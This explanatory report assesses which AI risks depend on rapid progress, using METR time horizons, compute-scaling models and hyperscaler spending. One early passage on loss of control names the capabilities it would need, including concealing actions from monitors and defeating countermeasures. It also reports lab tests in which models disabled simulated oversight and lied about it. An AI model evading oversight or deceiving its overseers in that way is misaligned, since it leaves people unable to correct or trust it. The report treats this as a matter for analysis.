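# AI risks that depend on rapid capability growth, and how to assess them if progress slows

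## What does it mean for an AI risk to depend on rapid progress?

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems can write text and software, analyse images and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. They have improved quickly since the early 2020s, and researchers, governments and the companies that build them have warned of many dangers, from cheap scams to the loss of human control over machines. Some of these warnings depend on the systems continuing to improve at the recent pace, which may not happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, sets out four scenarios for 2030 in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The scenarios were developed by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. According to that analysis, all four are plausible, and experts disagree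 about which is most likely. It is therefore useful to ask how much of each danger would remain if progress slowed.

"Loss of control" means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this would require systems that are able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and operate in a setting that gives them the opportunity. The necessary capabilities include carrying out long plans, concealing actions from monitors and defeating countermeasures. Researchers have seen early signs of these capabilities in the laboratory, where models told to pursue a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. The report judged that existing systems were still well short of the capabilities needed, but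 its evidence was published before December 2025, so this judgement does not cover the models of late 2026.

Fraud, unlike loss of control, does not depend on further progress in AI. Criminals can already get the tools to clone a relative's voice and phone to ask for money, and many of these tools are free or cheap and require no technical skill. The FBI counted AI-related scams for the first time in its report on internet crime in 2025, recording 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, out of nearly $21 billion lost to all cyber-enabled crime (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). These scams would continue even if every developer stopped training new models tomorrow. Loss of control would remain hypothetical for as long as the stop lasted, provided that existing systems really are not capable enough to cause it.

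### Capability level, pace and extent of use

Arguments about AI progress often fail to distinguish three quantities. The *capability level* is what the best AI systems can do at a given moment. The *pace* is how fast that level rises. The *extent of use* is how many people and organisations rely on AI systems, and how much they rely on them for. A *slowdown* is a lower but positive pace, and a *plateau* is a pace near zero. The *frontier* means the most capable models in existence and the developers who build them.

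These quantities can move separately. *Diffusion*, the spread of an existing capability to more users, cheaper hardware and openly released models, can continue through a plateau. For example, diagnostic systems that match human accuracy in research settings often take another three to five years to come into wide use in hospitals, because regulators have to approve them, clinics have to integrate them and doctors have to learn to use them. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher", also spreads existing capabilities. It cannot directly advance the frontier, because the teacher has to exist first, but it makes advanced abilities available to people with much less money.

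The pace of AI progress depends on inputs such as compute and better algorithms. *Compute* is the computing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models. It requires specialised chips, data centres and electricity. *Training* is the process by which a model learns from data. Each time the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it. *Inference* is the use of the model after training, for example to answer a question or write a program. *Algorithmic progress* means better methods that yield more capability from the same compute. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than its GPT-4.5, but it scored higher on a range of standard tests.

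A halt to training would not quite freeze AI capabilities, because people could still get more out of the models they had. "Reasoning" models work through intermediate steps before they answer, and they tend to do better with more compute for those steps. Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) showed this with a model called s1, whose results on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions rose substantially as they allowed it more compute per answer.

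### Four kinds of dependence

A risk can depend on progress in at least four ways. The names below are working labels, not established terms in the field.

- A *threshold-dependent* risk needs a capability level that no system has reached yet. A slowdown postpones it.
- A *pace-dependent* risk arises because change outruns adaptation. A slowdown shrinks it.
- A *feedback-dependent* risk needs AI to speed up AI research until progress accelerates itself. A slowdown that keeps the loop from starting holds the risk off; one that merely delays the loop postpones it.
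- An *exposure-dependent* risk builds up through the use of systems that already exist, whatever the frontier does. A slowdown at the frontier leaves it largely where it was.

The way a risk can depend on rapid progress is easiest to see in government. AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers may choose measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma". The dilemma would be milder if each generation of models stayed at the frontier for longer, because studies of one generation could then inform the rules for the next.

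AI systems already help with AI research, but that alone does not count as feedback. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes the mechanism. Much of AI research is software engineering, so a model that fully automated software engineering would speed up the research that produces its successors, and each successor would speed it up further. Whether this loop would be strong enough to matter is disputed. In a pilot study from before 2026, forecasters estimated the probability that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20 percent among specialists in AI forecasting and 8 percent among "superforecasters", generalists with a strong forecasting record.

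### Three tests

To assign the labels it helps to imagine a change in the trajectory and ask what happens to the danger.

- *The stop test.* If frontier training stopped today, would the risk remain? If so, it is at least partly exposure-dependent.
- *The half-speed test.* If the same capabilities arrived in twice the time, would the risk be smaller or only later? "Smaller" points to pace, "only later" to a threshold.
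- *The feedback test.* Does the risk need progress that accelerates itself?

The stop test assumes an end only to the training of new frontier models. People keep using, copying and distilling the old ones and running them with more inference compute, so they might still cross a capability threshold just above the present level. Anyone applying the half-speed test needs to state what everyone other than the developers does with the extra time. Extra years help if defenders and safety researchers keep working, but if they lose their funding when the developers do, the same danger arrives later and is about as large.

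Loss of control fails the stop test on the 2025 evidence, so it is threshold-dependent. Progress at half speed would delay the risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that slower progress could also reduce it, because people would have more time to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. As Gan points out, nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the danger, so part of the risk is likely pace-dependent, but the size of that part is uncertain. Some experts think AI systems will never acquire the capabilities needed for loss of control, in which case there would be no such risk to delay.

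By the feedback test, loss of control as defined above does not need self-accelerating progress, since steady progress could reach the same capabilities. But the version in which systems go from manageable to unmanageable within months, before anyone can correct a mistake, does need it.

"Loss of control" also covers a second mechanism. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the same assessment, distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine human control, from a "passive" kind, in which people hand important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. Organisations could keep doing this with their current models, so passive loss of control is to a considerable degree exposure-dependent. The labels have to apply to mechanisms, because one named risk may cover several.

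AI-assisted fraud would continue if AI progress stopped, but losses would not necessarily rise. The FBI says its figure for these losses may be too low, because it could confirm AI assistance in only $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. But the consultancy Javelin found that fraud and scam losses in the United States, on its own wider measure, fell by $9 billion in 2025 to $38 billion, while both criminals and banks were adopting AI tools. Javelin's lead analyst warned against taking comfort from the fall, because scammers increasingly steal information for later use instead of money, as Biometric Update's *Study finds AI fraud losses decline, but the risks are growing* reports. Fraud is exposure-dependent because it depends on how AI is used and how well people defend against it, and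 very little on the next frontier model.

A smaller part of the fraud risk also depends on the pace of progress, though none of it requires AI research to accelerate itself. One study found that tools for detecting deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio) do about 50 percent worse on real examples than on the outdated test sets researchers usually use. If fake voices and faces improved at half the speed, detectors would have a better chance of keeping up.

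It is harder to tell how much the risk from automated persuasion depends on rapid progress. In one experiment with 1,242 participants, people's beliefs about the answers to trivia questions moved by 17 percentage points after they talked with an AI system and by 9 after they talked with another person. Models that can do this already exist, so part of the risk would remain if progress stopped. It is unclear how large that part is, because there is little evidence from outside the laboratory. AI companies that investigated influence operations run with their models found little sign that people widely shared the output, and getting a message in front of an audience often costs more than writing it. Wider use could change that, since AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, and longer, more personal contact with a system appears to make its content more persuasive.

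Part of the persuasion risk also depends on models reaching a capability threshold. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models and found that those trained with more compute were more likely to change people's beliefs. Persuasion strong enough to prevail against competing messages, if it is possible at all, may require later models, in which case a slowdown would postpone it. Halving the speed of progress would reduce the risk only if audiences and platforms learned to resist in the meantime, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds mixed evidence for every countermeasure proposed so far. The risk clearly does not meet the feedback test.

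### Hazard rate and cumulative hazard

The tests sort risks into kinds. Saying how much smaller or later a risk becomes takes a measure of danger over time, and the usual one is the *hazard rate*: the chance per month that a harm happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the *cumulative hazard*, H. The probability that the harm happens at some point in the period is then

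P = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is the constant 2.718... and e^(−H) is the probability of getting through the whole period unharmed. Gan gives an example. A hazard rate of 0.01 a month for a year makes H = 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and the probability is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. The result is a little below 12 percent because each month's danger applies only if the earlier months passed without the harm. Over a long enough period H can go above 1, while the probability only creeps closer to 1.

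The formula suits a harm that can happen only once, such as an irreversible loss of control. For a recurring harm such as fraud, H is better read as the expected number of occurrences, though money lost per month is often more useful.

Whether a slowdown reduces a risk or only delays it depends on the end date of the assessment. The hazard rate of a threshold-dependent risk is zero until some system reaches the threshold. Suppose a slowdown moves that moment from 2030 to 2034. The probability of the harm by 2035 falls sharply, because the period up to 2035 then includes one dangerous year instead of five. With no end date, the probability might not fall at all.

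### State risks and step risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a related distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014). A *state risk* comes from being in a certain condition, and it grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A *step risk* comes from moving to a new condition and does not in general depend on how long the move takes. The summary in EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* describes AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

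According to *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, he judged that for humanity as a whole, the state risks of a world without advanced AI are low compared with the step risk of creating it. If so, waiting adds little risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* also gives weight to the risks from natural disasters and other man-made dangers, which accumulate while people wait for superintelligence.

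More recent work applies the distinction within AI development itself. In Gan's model, and in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), *state hazard* is danger per month spent at a capability level, and *step hazard* is danger per unit of capability gained. A deployed model has more chances to do harm the longer it runs. A newly trained and stronger model has properties that nobody yet knows. Write F for the capability level, h(F) for the state hazard and k(F) for the step hazard. Leaving safety research aside, the cumulative hazard is

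H = ∫ h(F) dt + ∫ k(F) dF

The first term adds up danger over time and the second over capability. If every stage of the same capability growth takes twice as long, the first term doubles and the second does not change. During a complete pause, only the first term grows. In the full models, safety knowledge scales both terms down, and slower growth leaves more time to build that knowledge before each capability level. Delay therefore lowers the total only if the added safety knowledge reduces it by more than the extra time increases it.

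The four labels do not correspond exactly to these two types. Exposure-dependent risks are close to state hazard at capability levels that AI has already reached, except that h would also have to rise as AI is used more. A threshold-dependent risk begins at the capability level where h or k stops being zero, so it may be either type, or both, as with loss of control.

The current formula doesn't cover pace-dependent risks, because step hazard depends on how far the frontier moves, not on how fast. To include them, we have to let the monthly hazard rise more than proportionally with the pace. Suppose it rises with the square of the pace. At half speed, the monthly hazard is then a quarter as large, but the climb takes twice as many months, so the total hazard is halved.

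Feedback-dependence describes what drives the pace of progress, and it affects risk through the path that F takes over time. A strong feedback loop shortens the time spent at each intermediate level, which reduces state hazard there. It also concentrates the step hazard of the whole rise in capability into a short period, leaving safety research little time to catch up.

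## How fast is AI improving, and how much would less compute slow it?

The hazard formulas above don't specify how the capability level rises over time. Estimating that requires a measure of the pace and a theory of what drives it. The best-known measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, both showed rapid progress through the autumn of 2026. The theory is more contested. In its simplest version, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of capabilities.

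### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 or 80 percent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker et al., 2025) proposed this measure because it was unclear what scores on ordinary tests meant for real work.

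METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates as it tests new models, explains how it measures time horizons. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. It runs each AI system on every task six times and fits a curve that gives the probability of success for any task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that probability is 50 percent.

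A two-hour horizon measures task length by how long people take, and AI agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, so the horizon does not cover everything a professional does in two hours. The people who set the times also had little context, so a "two-hour task" is closer to two hours of a new employee's work than of an experienced one's. The 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, not the odds on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

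The time horizon has grown exponentially, so its doubling time is the natural measure of pace. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months. In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has more tasks. In this version, the doubling time depends heavily on the starting year.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, original tasks | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
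| 2019 to 2025, Time Horizon 1.1 | about 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023, Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 7-fold |
| Since 2024, Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time of METR's time horizon at four months, which is eightfold growth in a year. The calculations below use that figure.

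The estimate of any one model's horizon is much less certain than the trend. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Later that month, METR (2026) judged that noise in the task lengths probably inflates the 50 percent horizons of the strongest models. Using one approach, METR estimated that these horizons should be about 30 percent lower, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent. In November, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias remains untested. If METR's testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, the analysis would underestimate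 both the length of those tasks and the rate of growth.

Multiplying the horizon by the same factor is also a bigger step in difficulty at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025. Part of the rapid growth between those models therefore came from passing through a range where longer tasks are hardly more difficult. This does not explain the growth since then, which has been above 30 minutes, where the paper finds that difficulty rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of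 the time a task takes humans.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Exponential growth appears as a straight line on the ECI scale, so a steady yearly gain in points corresponds to a constant doubling time. The best score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for its GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch used data to 1 September 2026 to estimate a trend of 14 points a year since September 2024.

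Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that, among the models METR had tested, each doubling of the 80 percent time horizon went with a gain of about five ECI points. By this rule of thumb, a gain of 14 to 16 points a year would mean that the horizon doubles every 3.8 to 4.3 months. This agrees with the four-month figure, but it assumes that the rule also holds for models stronger than those it was based on.

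Neither measure covers everything AI systems do. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these subjects, which suit reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) because a computer can check the answers. A fourth metric, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

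### Readings from late 2026

Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the company's models had gained points on its in-house version of the ECI 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement was less precise. It estimated that progress on well-defined tasks was roughly twice as fast as before, and possibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

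That judgement has clear weaknesses, several of which METR itself names. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much".

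It is also unclear how far one company's acceleration applies to the whole frontier. Naam argues that much of Anthropic's speed-up in the public record came from catching up with its rivals. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could show a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress, but says this reading fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Both points help explain how Anthropic's pace could double while the public ECI frontier stayed on trend.

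*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR updated its tests on 20 November, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities stayed on an exponential path, according to Newsroom America, but models did worse where the work called for judgement. For instance, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

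Data from actual research work point to shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23 to 46 percent on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Since the October rate on the longer tasks was higher than the March rate on tasks half as long, the length of task that the agents could complete 23 percent of the time more than doubled in seven months.

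Progress is less clear when agents must be highly reliable. Naam calculates that OpenAI's agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about 9 minutes. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam's OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, but no plausible adjustment would close a 33-fold gap. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would suggest. AI therefore improved quickly in late 2026 on tasks a computer can score, but its pace on other tasks is less certain.

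### What a slowdown would look like

In these measures, a slowdown means a longer doubling time or fewer index points a year, and it would take a while to show. If the doubling time went from four months to eight, the horizon would grow 1.7-fold in six months instead of 2.8-fold. That gap is smaller than the error METR could not rule out for its strongest models. After a full year, the horizon would have grown 2.8-fold instead of eightfold, a difference that is much easier to see.

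Saturated tests make progress harder to measure. A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it, so their scores plateau even if the models keep improving.

A test near its limit can also hide a slowdown. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, and in May 2026 it added Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The suite could not reliably distinguish a later model with a 20-hour horizon from one with a 60-hour horizon. The upward bias near the suite's limit can also make growth appear to continue after it has weakened.

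Harder tests can measure progress only if evaluators also run older models on them. When METR re-estimated 14 models for Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed. Comparing a new model's score on the new suite with an older model's score on the old suite would have counted that difference as progress.

Gaps in public test results can also look like a slowdown. METR does not test every release. A copy of its page from August 2026 listed no published time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. Developers may also keep their strongest models private, so public scores could stall while capabilities keep improving.

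### From compute to capabilities

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a simple link between compute and the time horizon. They begin with

Y = f(A × C)

where Y is the 50 percent time horizon, C is the compute used to train a model and A measures the quality of the algorithms. If better methods double A, a developer can get the same horizon from half the compute. The product A × C is called *effective compute*.

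Algorithms improve because researchers try out ideas, and trying them out takes compute as well. Write E for the compute spent on experiments. The speed at which A rises is

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ and β are positive constants. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experiments raise that rate. Past improvements lower it, because researchers find the easy ideas first.

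For A to grow at a constant rate, E^λ and A^β have to grow equally fast. This gives

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

While compute is growing as quickly as it has been, Whitfill and colleagues expect A to approach this path with a half-life of months.

The growth of the time horizon depends on both parts of effective compute. Write s for the percentage by which Y rises when effective compute rises by one percent. Then

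growth of Y = s × (growth of C + growth of A)

Suppose that developers increase training compute and experimental compute at the same rate. Substituting the expression for A gives

growth of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Slower growth in compute therefore means smaller increases in the size of training runs and fewer additional experiments to improve the algorithms.

The result is useful for forecasting only if s stays constant, and Whitfill and colleagues argue that it has. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon and compute each grew at a roughly constant rate, which in these equations requires a constant s. If s is constant, the function f is a power law, and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. This is inferred from past data, so it might not hold for later models.

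"Growth" here means a compound rate, so halving it would mean, for example, that compute doubles every year instead of quadrupling. Developers would still be adding a great deal of compute, but the time horizon would take twice as long to double. If compute stopped growing, experiments would continue and algorithms would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year, so capabilities would gradually level off.

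### The check on Llama and Qwen

If the theory is right, models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute should fall on a straight line when time horizon is plotted against compute on logarithmic scales. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of openly released models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They inferred most of the time horizons from other tests. They also ran METR's own tasks on the Llama models, though less carefully than METR usually does.

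A single slope fitted the 30 data points well, with an R-squared of 0.906 (1 would be a perfect fit). But the trend flattened for the largest models, which gained less from extra compute than the theory predicts.

The way the Llama models were trained may explain this. Their developers trained the small and large models on the same body of text, so the ratio of data to model size varied. That ratio has probably stayed closer to constant in the models that METR tests. To adjust for the difference, the researchers replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have produced the same training result, assuming the best balance of model size and data. This raised R-squared to 0.949.

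Some flattening remained, and a curve that allowed for it fitted slightly better, at 0.972. If the curve does flatten, each further gain needs a larger increase in compute, so a compute slowdown delays progress more. The delay to a one-week time horizon is then seven years instead of two. The check supports a roughly constant s across four orders of magnitude of compute, but it uses only two families of models, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider it decisive.

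It also gives a rough estimate of algorithmic progress. The fitted value of s is about 0.454, so ten times as much effective compute makes the horizon a little under three times as long. For the horizon to grow 3.3-fold a year, as it did on the seven-month trend, effective compute has to grow about 14-fold. If training compute grows fourfold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 3.5-fold. Whitfill and colleagues also estimate 3.5-fold a year, but with a 95 percent interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. They report that their estimate closely matches the one in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Ho and colleagues, a team drawn largely from Epoch AI. The newer estimate includes gains from training after the initial phase, which the older one leaves out.

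### The projection and the models of 2026

To estimate what a slowdown might do, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, which the press reported in September 2025. They converted dollars into computing operations, assuming that the price per operation would keep falling at its past rate. In the resulting projection, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

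On this path, AI systems reach a one-month time horizon at 50 percent success in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80 percent success, they reach it seven years later than they would on the old trend. The delay is longer because 80 percent horizons start out shorter, so more of the increase needed to reach one month happens during the years of slow growth.

The models of 2026 were ahead of the trend behind these dates. GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes in August 2025, so a seven-month doubling time would have given about 7 hours in March 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated around then, reached at least 16 hours. The forecast's starting point is therefore out of date, although this result does not test the predicted slowdown, which starts in 2028. The starting point matters because slower compute growth does not delay milestones that AI systems reach before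 it begins.

For the horizon to grow from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours, it has to increase 10.4-fold, or about 3.4 doublings. The table shows how long this would take if the horizon doubles every four months, and if it doubles every eight months because compute growth halves immediately. The 80 percent column starts from 4 hours, Naam's reading of METR's chart for Claude Mythos Preview.

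| | 50 percent success | 80 percent success |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in early 2026 | 16 hours | 4 hours |
| Doublings needed to reach 167 hours | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| Months at a four-month doubling time | 13.5 | 21.5 |
| Months if compute growth halves | 27 | 43 |

Starting from spring 2026, AI would reach the 50 percent milestone in mid-2027 on the fast path and in mid-2028 on the slow one. Both dates are well before the 2033 projection. If the true starting horizon were 60 percent lower, the largest error METR allows for, the fast path would take about five months longer. Naam calculates a horizon of only 16 minutes for real work at OpenAI. Getting from there to a month at 80 percent success would take 9.3 doublings, or about three years on the fast path and six on the slow one. A given slowdown therefore delays distant capabilities more than near ones.

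The speed of progress in 2026 is a problem for the theory. If s is 0.454, effective compute must grow nearly 100-fold a year for the horizon to rise eightfold. If training compute grows fourfold, algorithms would have to improve about 24-fold a year, far above the central estimate of 3.5. Algorithms may have improved that fast. Alternatively, s may be too low for newer models, since it comes from models released in 2024 and developers train newer ones heavily on programming and mathematics.

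Evidence from Anthropic points in the same direction. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the company's acceleration. It attributes around 80 percent of the current speed-up to the use of AI in research, though this estimate is very uncertain. These findings do not quite refute the theory, because the theory also includes experimental compute, which may have grown faster. According to Naam's summary, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the pace of progress still depends heavily on compute. Outsiders cannot settle this while Anthropic keeps the most informative evidence confidential.

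### Can research labour replace compute?

The simple theory assumes that compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress, and that the number or productivity of researchers does not. This assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI research accelerates itself without extra compute.

Whitfill and colleagues also try a version in which algorithmic progress needs both compute and labour. Using estimates for OpenAI, whose staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year, they find that halving compute growth would cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. In the example above, reaching 167 hours would take about 25 months instead of 27, so hiring people at the usual rate makes little difference.

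AI agents might make a larger difference. On the same estimates, if compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year before the halving, effective research labour would have to grow about 7.5-fold a year to offset it fully. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the best internal model made them around 12 times as productive in October 2026, double the figure from a few months earlier. Growth that fast would be enough for a while. But METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

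In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reaches a similar figure by another route. Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the Anthropic assessment, reasons that labour is only one input to better algorithms, which are only one input to capabilities. To double the overall pace, AI assistance would have to speed up researchers' work four- to ninefold at first, and perhaps tenfold by now. It would also have to keep improving to hold the new pace, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. A one-time productivity gain would therefore not offset a long compute slowdown.

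Agents also need compute. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of coding agents in October 2026 would have cost $2,400 at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. For each researcher in the heaviest-using tenth, it would have cost at least $23,000. A developer short of compute would have to choose between running agents, running experiments and training the next model, so agents' labour can at best partly substitute for compute.

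### Lead times

Compute growth could slow even if developers want to keep spending. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argue that a slowdown is likely because larger expansions have longer lead times, meaning more time passes between the decision to build and when the new computers are ready for use.

Suppose a developer expands its compute tenfold in each round of building. Compute grows about 4.6-fold a year if a round takes 18 months, but only about 2.2-fold a year if it takes 36 months, so it takes twice as long to double. Under the simple theory, a four-month doubling time for the time horizon would then become eight months, even though each expansion was as large as before.

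Long lead times also delay the effect of investment decisions. Data centres already under construction would keep adding compute after a developer cut its plans, and developers would then need months more to train models on the new machines. A fall in investment could therefore be well under way before it affected the time horizon.

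## Could cost slow AI development?

Like long lead times, a shortage of money could slow the growth of compute. In 2026 the largest technology companies spent record sums on AI infrastructure, but in the autumn investors became much less willing to pay for it. Share prices fell and some borrowing became very expensive. As of their last reports in late October, the biggest builders still planned to spend more in 2027.

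### From revenue to capabilities

People and businesses pay developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to use their models. These developers rent most of their computers from *hyperscalers*, the companies with the largest data-centre networks, and from *neoclouds*, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Both buy the chips and build the data centres, partly with borrowed money. The developers use some of the computers to serve customers and the rest to run experiments and train models. Google and Meta also train models in their own data centres.

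Disappointing revenue takes a long time to work through this chain. A developer can first draw on its savings. OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report of 3 December. Hyperscalers have also committed to spending years ahead. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, and that Meta's leases on two data centres it partly owns will not start until 2028 and 2029.

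Companies can get chips sooner than they can construct buildings, but chips still take time to arrive. The Decoder's *Big Tech commits at least $610 billion to AI* (2026) reports that Google's chief executive told analysts in February that supply-chain lead times were growing. Because training adds months more, a decision by the hyperscalers in early 2027 to build less might not affect frontier models until 2028 or later.

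A cash shortage at a developer could affect AI development much faster. The developer could switch computers from research to serving paying customers within days, and its next model would then come later or be smaller.

### Record spending and shrinking cash

*Capital spending* is money spent on things that last for years, such as buildings and computers. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720 to $740 billion on this in 2026, by Fitzgerald's count. They spent $410 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026).

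Most of these companies can no longer cover the cost from their own operations. The four and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) calculates that this was $31.8 billion more than the cash their operations generated, and that only Microsoft covered its spending with operating cash. The others drew on reserves or raised money.

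The largest spenders on AI have less and less room to keep spending. Their free cash flow, the operating cash left after capital spending, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year for the top four. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026) reported in July that Alphabet, Google's parent, had its first quarter of negative free cash flow since it went public in 2004. That month the ratings firm Moody's estimated the direct debt of six companies building AI infrastructure at about $460 billion. Its rival S&P had just downgraded Oracle to one notch above junk, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026).

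### Investors' doubts

In October 2026 the research firm Gartner forecast that AI providers would spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. It estimated that the owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover the spending, the financing costs and a 12 percent return, but forecast at most $3.6 trillion, according to IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026).

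Some of what the companies build by 2030 will keep earning money afterwards, so the gap does not mean that half the investment is lost. If spending continues as planned, Gartner expects the 12 percent return at the end of 2032 at the earliest. It forecasts that many owners will wait too long for their money and have to write down their assets, not that data centres will stand empty.

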